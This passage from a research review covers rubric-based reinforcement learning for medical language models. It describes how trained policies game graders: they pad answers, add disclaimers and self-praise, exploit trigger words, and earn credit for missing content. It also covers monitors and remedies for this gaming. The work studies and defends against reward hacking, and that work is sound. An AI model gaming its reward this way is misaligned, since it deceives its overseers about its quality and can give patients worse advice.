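| Revised on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised on four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
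| Revised on four pairs from a more varied pool | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In finance, the same steps raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%. Revising the criteria on merely good answers hardly helped in health, which suggests that the content of the new criteria mattered more than their number. But the trained health model still lost about two thirds of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so they measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench gain is more independent because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

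The revised rubrics were still poor at separating strong answers. The first drafts agreed with GPT-4.1's choice in 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of strong ones. After four revisions, agreement on the strong pairs rose to 48 to 49%. Guessing would give 50%, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, so in some of these failures the rubric gave both answers the same score rather than choosing the wrong one. In longer training runs, the better rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

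### Do finer scales help?

A simpler way to break ties is to give the grader a longer scale. The usual objection is that scores would be inconsistent, because few rubrics define the difference between a 6 and a 7. Even physicians disagree about borderline answers when the only choices are yes and no.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this trade-off in training. For each criterion, the grader gave either a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies with two graders on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science questions, and a stronger model scored the results. The longer scale reduced tied rewards in all eight settings. It produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, seven of eight with the larger grader (20 billion parameters) but only three of eight with the smaller one (3 billion). The gains were small. On HealthBench, the larger grader's scores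 from 0 to 10 raised one policy's score from 0.158 to 0.164 and the other's from 0.261 to 0.269.

The longer scale did not make the grader more accurate. The larger grader agreed less often with the majority of three stronger models in all four settings, and written explanations matched the verdict less often in seven of eight settings. However, repeated scores were more consistent in seven of eight settings, contrary to the usual objection to longer scales. Judging all the criteria in one call saved money but brought ties back and raised the share of groups with identical rewards in every setting.

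Evidence from human raters is less direct. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind RubricHub) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the two groups, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100, so it did not fall steadily as the scale got longer. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment varied the range of scores rather than the number of levels. On open-ended questions, the task closest to advice, agreement was much lower, peaking at 0.570 on the 0 to 10 scale.

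In other training experiments, simple verdicts worked at least as well as finer ratings. In *RubricRL* (2025), on image generation, training with yes-or-no scores gave 84.7% on an accuracy test, against 81.7% with continuous scores, although finer scores may suit gradual qualities such as colour. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) describes ratings on a single scale as frequent but noisy feedback, and reports better results from adding up yes-or-no verdicts. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, four levels of credit for each group of criteria did no better than two (36.3 against 36.8 on appropriateness).

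Adding up many simple verdicts gives a finely graded total without asking the grader to make fine distinctions. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains that independent mistakes on separate criteria partly cancel in the sum. With 16 equally weighted criteria, the random error in the average is a quarter of the error on a single criterion. A bias that affects every verdict does not cancel. Different sets of verdicts can also give the same total, as answers B and C did. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) therefore weights each criterion by how well it separates the policy's current answers. On the harder medical and science criteria, this weighting scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO.

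Comparing answers in pairs avoids the scale. For eight answers, it needs 28 comparisons per criterion instead of eight scores, and on HealthBench it added little to Motwani and colleagues' other changes (a 14.6% gain with comparisons and 13.4% without). They suggest that health criteria are concrete enough for a grader to score directly. With forced comparisons, the grader must also pick a winner when two answers are equally good, and if it tends to pick the longer one, training will reward length.

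## How does training exploit a grader's mistakes and biases?

A coarse score can reward the wrong behavior even when the grader applies the rubric perfectly. Real graders also make mistakes, some of which depend on an answer's wording. If a wording earns undeserved credit, training makes the model use it more often.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this effect by training the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under two different graders, with all other settings the same. Each run used 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model with downloadable weights. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the graders' verdicts, using the same rubrics and instructions.

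Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only newly credited criteria. Every 25 training steps, the policy answers the same 300 test questions. A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not at the previous check.

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the bicarbonate question is in the test set. At one check the grader credits only the formula and the patient's figures. At the next it also credits the 150 mEq dose (5 points), the reason for a partial correction (4) and the reading of severity (2). All three panel members reject the dose, because the answer recommends only "a cautious first dose". Two reject the reason, and none rejects the reading of severity. The rate is the share of newly credited points that all three members reject, which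 is 5 ÷ 11, or 45%. A majority vote would give 9 ÷ 11, or 82%, so requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative.

Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in a parallel experiment on science questions. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak grader also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

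The rate ignores credits that the policy loses and can count a borderline criterion several times if it flips between "met" and "not met", so these figures don't measure the share of all credits that are false. GPT-4.1 graded the policy's replies to 1,000 HealthBench conversations throughout training, and those grades give a better idea of what happened to the answers.

| Training step | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader | Panel's score, weak grader |
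|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.365 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 | 0.369 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 | 0.379 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 | 0.360 |

The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose until step 200, then lost about a fifth of the gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%, but their scores give 19%.) The fall is only 1.5 points out of 100, and they ran each configuration once, so chance could explain part of it. The final difference between the policies trained with the two graders is larger, at 3.9 points.

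Other medical experiments found the same divergence. *Rubric Dropout* trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and tested it on the harder part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini's score for the test answers climbed to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader, gave the policy at most 31.2%, near step 240, and an average of 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. Both this experiment and Mahmoud and colleagues' work come from Scale AI. *MetaRubric*, from a university in Singapore, also reports that the training reward rose while a panel's score fell. This happened with both GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, so the problem isn't confined to one old model.

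The reference graders are also models and may share blind spots with the training graders. A constant bias could not explain these results because, as *Rubric Dropout* points out, it would move the stronger grader's whole curve up or down, but wouldn't make that curve fall while the other one rises. An error that changes with the policy's style could still cause that pattern.

### Why a tolerable error rate grows

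Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues list its false-positive rate as 10.3% and its false-negative rate as 6.8%. The three figures add up to 100%, so the two "rates" are shares of all verdicts. They don't measure how often the grader accepts an unmet criterion or what share of its credits are false.

We can roughly estimate the share of the grader's credits that are false. The panel gave the untrained policy a score of about 0.25, so suppose that 25 of every 100 criteria are really met. The grader would credit about 18 of these and about 10 of the 75 unmet criteria, so about 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, would be false. The same calculation gives 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. Both estimates are close to the measured exploitation rates early in training, although they ignore the criteria's weights and mix the panel's majority and unanimous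 verdicts.

If these errors were random, they would do limited harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards and give a formula for a yes-or-no reward with random errors:

remaining signal = 1 − (share of unmet criteria accepted) − (share of met criteria rejected)

For GPT-4o-mini this is about 1 − 0.14 − 0.27 = 0.59, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Learning would be slower but would still go in the right direction. Random errors can also lower the final result if the training budget is fixed, but the policy can't learn to exploit them, because no kind of answer triggers them reliably.

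Training can amplify a grader's error when the error depends on an answer's wording. Suppose 20 of 100 sampled answers get credit for a criterion. Fifteen of them meet it, and five contain a vague phrase that the grader wrongly accepts, so a quarter of the credits are false. Training makes both kinds of answer more common. If the policy lacks the knowledge to meet the criterion in more than 30 answers but can put the phrase in the other 70, the false share can grow to 70%. This happens even though the grader would still score any particular answer the same way, because the policy now produces more of the answers that the grader misjudges.

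*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested how a grader's errors affect training on arithmetic problems, where a program can check the answers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "python", the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for this policy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", the policy added it to mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3% as its answers came to receive equal rewards.

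The outcome depended largely on how often the untrained policy already produced the trigger and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on either side of the correct number. When Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept near misses on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse.

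*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in explanations of access-control decisions. A policy trained against a checker that did not penalize irrelevant reasons learned to pad its explanations. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

None of these controlled tests involves medicine, and most of the training studies that Gupta and Joshi review use mathematics and models from the Qwen family. But medical graders seem to make the more dangerous error, which is giving credit that an answer doesn't deserve. In *Rubric Dropout*, late in training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the stronger grader did not on about 40% of all criteria. It refused credit that the stronger grader gave on no more than 3.1%.

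### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues also examined why the graders gave false credit. GPT-5.4 read the two sides' explanations for 53,447 disputed verdicts in medicine and science and described each mistake in a sentence. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. One of their medical criteria requires an answer to state that, in pregnancy, plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood. The invented answers below show how the types differ on this criterion.

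| Answer that wrongly gets credit | Mistake | Share of false credits |
|---|---|---|
| "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." | Accepts part of the criterion; the dilution is missing | 36.0% |
| "A slightly low haemoglobin is normal in pregnancy, even though you make more red cells." | Takes an implied explanation as stated | 34.6% |
| "Low haemoglobin is common in pregnancy because the baby needs iron." | Accepts the right topic in place of the right claim | 29.4% |

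The harm varies. The first answer leaves out a consequence that a reader might work out, while the third gives a different explanation. In the bicarbonate case, a grader that accepted "a cautious first dose" as recommending 150 mEq would reward an answer that a clinician could not act on.

The grading instructions already required the grader to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it. Yet the most common cause of false credit, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting an answer that contained only one of two required elements. Splitting such criteria in two should reduce this error, but not the errors a grader makes when it infers unstated content or checks only the topic.

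The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A better grader therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. One weakness of the classification is that GPT-5.4 was on the panel that had rejected the credits and was told to explain the training grader's mistake, so it had no option to say that the grader was right.

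### Credit for missing content

Graders sometimes give an answer credit for a criterion when the required information or action is entirely absent, which *MetaRubric* calls vacuous credit. In one example, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy's answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions. It neither asks for the location nor gives a schedule, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

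*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon) measured how often this happens, using 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. One removed everything that met the criterion and kept the general remarks, and the other did the reverse. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers without the required content, compared with 93.1% of those without the general remarks. GPT-5.4-mini did better, but it still credited 69.8% of the first group and 95.0% of the second. The exact figures depend on GPT-5.5 having removed all the relevant content.

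Their remedy asks the grader for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion:

credit = the lowest of satisfaction, coverage and support

Satisfaction is the usual judgement of whether the answer meets the criterion. Coverage records whether the required information or action is present, and support records whether the evidence backs it up. In the stent case, a mistaken satisfaction score of 1 no longer matters if coverage is 0. An answer that states the wrong dose covers the topic but fails on satisfaction.

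The same grader gives all three scores, so a persuasive answer could still mislead it on all of them. As a separate check, a small model takes a multiple-choice test about the case using only the policy's answer. The method also revises vague criteria during training, for instance from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a revision only if the grader then agrees better with a reference panel on held-out answers.

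This raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test with an answer key, by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with ordinary GRPO. The accuracy results on the harder part of HealthBench are less clear.

| Policy | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

Dr. GRPO changes the training algorithm but not the grader's verdicts, yet it achieves most of the same improvement and does slightly better with one policy. Removing the coverage and support checks from the full method lowered the Qwen3-4B score by 1.22 points, so the checks probably help. But each result comes from a single training run, and differences this small could be due to chance.

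### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, a grader's biases are mixed together and nobody knows an answer's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built an environment called CHERRL, in which they add one known bias to a normal rubric score:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has a chosen feature, otherwise 0)

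The feature that earns the bonus might be certain words, a blessing such as a wish for good health, a particular format, or self-praise, meaning praise of the answer's own quality. Self-praise differs from self-preference, which is a grader's bias toward answers from its own model family. The policy, Qwen3-4B, sees only the questions. Because the researchers record the clean score separately, they can date the start of hacking to when the bonus makes up a growing part of the reward and the feature becomes common among high-scoring answers.

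| HealthBench training | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Final HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | – | – | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise left the policy 6.7 points worse than before training. The other two policies ended slightly better than they began but missed most of the benefit of clean training. A developer who compared them only with the starting policy would see an improvement and might miss the problem.

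The odds ratio helps explain how soon the policy learned to exploit each bias. It compares how common a feature is among good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and among the rest during the first 60 steps. If 10 of 100 good answers and 16 of 100 others contain self-praise, the ratio is (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (16 ÷ 84), or 0.58. A low ratio means that good answers contain the feature less often, so rewarding them initially discourages it, while a ratio near 1 means that rewarding them does not. Across the six runs with hacking, three on HealthBench and three on general instruction-following, the policy generally learned features with higher ratios earlier. Six runs are too few to establish a precise relationship.

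The self-praise result shows that short trials can miss hacking. A developer who stopped after 400 steps would have seen none from this bias, which later did the most damage.

The policy never exploited two of the eight planted biases: the format bonus on HealthBench and the blessing bonus on the instruction-following task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely on those tasks for training to reinforce them. It might still exploit them in a longer run. Features that are harder to write also spread more slowly. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format in only 66% of 300 attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. On the instruction-following task, where the policy did exploit the format bonus, the format spread more slowly than the other exploited features.

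CHERRL makes cause and effect unusually clear, but a bonus of 0.5 is large because a clean score above 0.5 already counts as success. Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and biases with lower odds ratios still took longer to appear. The clean score also comes from a model, so it may contain biases that the researchers did not add.

### Making shortcuts less reliable

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* interrupts this by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step, while scoring all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points spread evenly over ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 5 points, but the first is either 0 or 10 while the second is usually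 between 3 and 7. The training signal is therefore much noisier for an advantage that depends on one trick than for a broad improvement.

Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average late score on the harder part of HealthBench from 28.2% to 30.1%. The share of all criteria given false credit fell from 40.4% to 37.2%. The best score during training hardly changed (31.5% against 31.2%), so the method mainly slowed the later decline. A developer who knew to stop near step 240 would have done about as well without dropping any criteria. Dropping criteria with similar meanings together worked better, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same habit.

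In this experiment, giving extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most had the opposite effect, lowering the late score to 27.0% and raising false credit to 42.2%. Yazdani and colleagues reported gains from a related weighting, but the criteria that best separate the current answers may also be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

Another option is to use a trusted grader for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tests, using a correct checker at every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse took a correct checker at every second step, and the policy usually still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning. In medicine, the trusted grader would have to be a stronger grader, and its own mistakes would limit the benefit.

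### Warning signs during training

The most direct way to detect exploitation is to have stronger graders mark a sample of the policy's answers at regular intervals. This is expensive: the stronger grader in *Rubric Dropout* cost about 20 times as much as the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no grader. To measure it, they show the rubric to the policy, sample 10 answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate how probable those answers are under the policy with and without the rubric in its prompt.

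gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric), per token

Suppose the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the first average to −0.95 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.15. What the policy tends to write without the rubric is now closer to what it would write with it. Under the weak grader, the gap shrank for a while and then stalled or widened again, while under the strong grader it kept shrinking until the end of training.

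Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In the medical runs with the weak grader, the peaks coincided for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Using the gap to decide when to stop training would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points using the training reward. Stopping at the right time therefore helped only a little here. The gap also measures closeness to the rubric, so it can't be used to detect important omissions from the rubric.

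Wang and colleagues tried to detect hacking from the training logs. They gave an AI agent the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the planted bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut, counted how often it occurred, and narrowed down when it became common. It flagged all six hacked runs, and its onset estimates differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. On HealthBench, it dated the self-praise to step 454, while the reference was step 460. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six runs.

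The agent's advantage probably comes from comparing answers over time, since a single polite or confident answer may look harmless. But all six runs contained hacking, so this test doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, and several weaker biases together could be harder to spot.

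## Can a model score higher and advise worse when the rubric is applied correctly?

A model can score higher and advise worse even when strong graders apply the rubric correctly. Training can cause this if the rubric doesn't penalize a fault, or if it lets minor points make up for a serious omission.

### Opposite verdicts with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found this in the medical model they trained under the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference panel of three frontier models compared its answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Because the same graders made both comparisons, a weak grader can't explain the reversal.

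In the rubric-free comparison, the graders also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average, which fits the large fall in conciseness. Factual correctness also fell, but its rating scale partly counts errors (a 7 means none, a 5 means one or two, and a 3 means three or four), so a longer answer can get a lower rating even if the same share of its statements is false. That seems to be roughly what happened. As answers to a question met more of the criteria that reward including something, they contained more incorrect claims (a correlation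 of 0.20), but the share of incorrect claims hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). The extra false statements could still harm a patient.

The graders also had instructions to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it means the 78.4% partly reflects the wording of the instructions, and no clinicians judged these pairs.

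A better grader limited the decline in the overall rating. In the medical runs, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader, more than twice as much as with the strong one.

### What to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics focus too much on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 questions by what each one checks. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the total weight. Those for specific statements carried 49.4% of the total, and the rest were for lists of items, style, safety disclaimers and mentions of a topic. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group.

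The imbalance is hard to avoid, because an expert can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer might mislead. These rubrics came from RubricHub, which had also left penalty criteria out of its reward.

Training improved what the rubrics rewarded. The share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can add "consult your doctor" to almost any answer. Specific statements, which require medical knowledge, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

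These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with more avoidance criteria.

They also tested the policy on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The overall rubric-free rating fell by only 0.24 points, and they suggest that the more balanced rubrics explain the smaller effect. But the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't explain a smaller drop in a rating that doesn't use them. Length may be a better explanation, since answers to HealthBench questions grew 1.7-fold instead of nearly threefold.

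### Trading a critical item for minor ones

Additive scoring is the other possible cause. Suppose a user has crushing chest pain. The critical criterion, "tells the user to call an ambulance", is worth 10 points. Eight minor criteria, such as "explains what an ECG is", are worth 2 points each, so the maximum is 26. If the rubric groups the critical criterion with two of the minor ones, an answer must meet all three to earn their combined 14 points.

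| Invented answer | Additive score | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for an ambulance and meets the two minor criteria in the group | 14/26 = 0.54 | 14/26 = 0.54 |
| Meets all eight minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance | 16/26 = 0.62 | 12/26 = 0.46 |

Additive scoring ranks the answer that could kill the user higher, and grouping reverses the order. But the result depends on which criteria share a group. If the group contained two minor criteria that the first answer misses, that answer would score only 4 points to the second answer's 12. Tripling the weight of the critical criterion instead would also put the first answer ahead, by 34 points to 16. The example shows that additive scoring can rank answers wrongly, but training experiments are needed to find out which remedy works.

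### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions with additive scoring and measured the model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers held out of training.

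Across three runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller experiment, more than half of the drop in appropriateness occurred in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. The first requires suitably urgent advice that isn't buried in a long text. The reply may well have contained the important advice, but a worried parent would have had to search for it. The second requires the reply to ask for the missing facts or explain what to do in each likely situation.

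Both measures use language models as judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the scores above, and in rubric-free comparisons it chose the untrained model in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner. GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. The effect has the same direction with either judge, but its size differs.

The training grader's mistakes may also have contributed. A model from its family marked many consensus criteria as met that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet, and the share of such disagreements rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after it. The experiment therefore separates a flawed reward from a flawed grader less cleanly than Mahmoud and colleagues did. But grading errors can't be the whole explanation, because the same judge's scores rose for coverage and fell for appropriateness.

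### How ProRubric groups criteria

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, applies the grouping idea. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. The model then rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, which describes a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The grader gives one verdict per group, and each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

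Grouping changes what each criterion is worth:

gain from meeting a criterion = (group's weight ÷ total weight) × probability that the answer meets the rest of the group

In the chest-pain example, a minor criterion is always worth 2/26, or 0.08, under additive scoring. Suppose instead that it belongs to the group with the critical criterion, that the policy meets the group's other minor criterion 80% of the time, and that it meets each criterion independently. The minor criterion is then worth 0.04 if the policy mentions an ambulance in only 10% of answers, and 0.39 if it does so in 90%. A minor criterion is therefore worth little until the policy usually meets the critical one, after which it can be worth far more than its original weight.

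In one real rubric, the user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the rubric's 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%, from the other groups. The emergency group also requires advice on not eating or drinking, so an answer that sends the user straight to hospital but omits this advice earns nothing for the group.

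The edit test described earlier shows how the incentives differ before any training. The figures are changes in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Additive | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a medical item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the most important recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
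| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Grouping removes most of the score gained by merely mentioning relevant terms, and ProRubric penalises the needless test. But deleting the most important recommendation lowers the score only slightly under every reward, even though grouping is supposed to solve the problem of critical omissions.

### What the ablations show

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with variants of the reward. In the table, β is the strength of the drift penalty, which they did not use in the main runs.

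| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Holistic | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
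| Additive, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Additive, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, β = 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under additive scoring, but appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's. Holistic scoring did equally well without any grouping or rewriting. GPT-5.6-luna rated ProRubric slightly below both holistic scoring and plain grouping, and rated all three above additive scoring. For medicine, the evidence for moving away from additive scoring is stronger than the evidence for ProRubric in particular.

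The reweighted rubric tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and lightly penalised needless tests. This should have helped if the main problem were answers that omit a critical item in favour of minor ones, as in the chest-pain example. It didn't, perhaps because the policy's answers usually include as much as possible and bury the critical item.

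*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length is not the cause, because answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened ones, yet scored almost 10 points higher. But the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and every trained policy in the table that scored above 40 wrote fewer than 5,000 characters. Length may therefore be part of the problem, although it can't explain the results alone.

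The researchers also say that a drift penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning. That is nearly true for additive scoring, where the penalty that restored most of the appropriateness left a coverage gain of only 1.8 points. But ProRubric with β = 0.01 looks better than they suggest. It gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 points of appropriateness, which may be the best compromise in the table.

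Fine-tuning the same model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by its rubric score, did better still. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7). The quality of the original answers may explain much of this, and accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, fell by 5.7 points. Still, rubrics may be safer for choosing examples to imitate than as a reward that a policy is trained to maximize.

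### Missing penalties or additive scoring?

The ablations are direct evidence that additive scoring contributes to the problem. Plain grouping and holistic scoring left every criterion's wording unchanged. Appropriateness rose by 8.9 points with plain grouping and 10.7 with holistic scoring, which recovered only about a third of the loss.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports another experiment relevant to the theory of missing penalties. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

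| Scoring method | Appropriateness, original rubric | Appropriateness, with the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Holistic | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The added criterion helped by 6 to 8 points under every scoring method, and changing the scoring method helped by 9 to 11 points with or without the added criterion. The two remedies therefore seem to address largely separate problems, and neither theory is enough alone. Where the researchers report coverage, it did not fall in these comparisons.

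The criterion requires nearly the same thing as the consensus criteria, so part of its benefit may come from training the model on what the test measures. The training grader also applied it poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of the "unmet" verdicts on the untrained model's answers and judged 52% of them unwarranted. The criterion might help more with a more accurate grader.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that strong graders can reach opposite verdicts with and without a rubric, but they didn't vary the balance of the criteria or how they were added up. A decisive experiment would vary both and ask clinicians to judge the answers. The penalties would also need to be large, because under additive scoring a policy can offset a small one by adding a few facts.

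Even with the added criterion, ProRubric stayed 11 points below the untrained model. One likely reason is that it still rewards extra content, because points from one group can make up for a shortfall in another. Adding substantial material that the user hadn't requested raised the additive reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item.

Advice doesn't always get worse, however. Physicians clearly preferred the policy trained in ResidencyRL, whose reward heavily penalized unsafe treatments and invented facts. But the model, training and task also differed, so the result doesn't show that the penalties caused the preference.

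### Charging for length

Developers can also correct a benchmark score for length. HealthBench Professional, a newer version based on clinicians' chats, introduced this formula, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, applies it to HealthBench Hard as well:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

On HealthBench Hard, the length penalty per character, c, is 0.0000784, so an answer loses 7.8 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters above 2,000. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The deduction on HealthBench Professional is 2.9 points per 1,000 characters.

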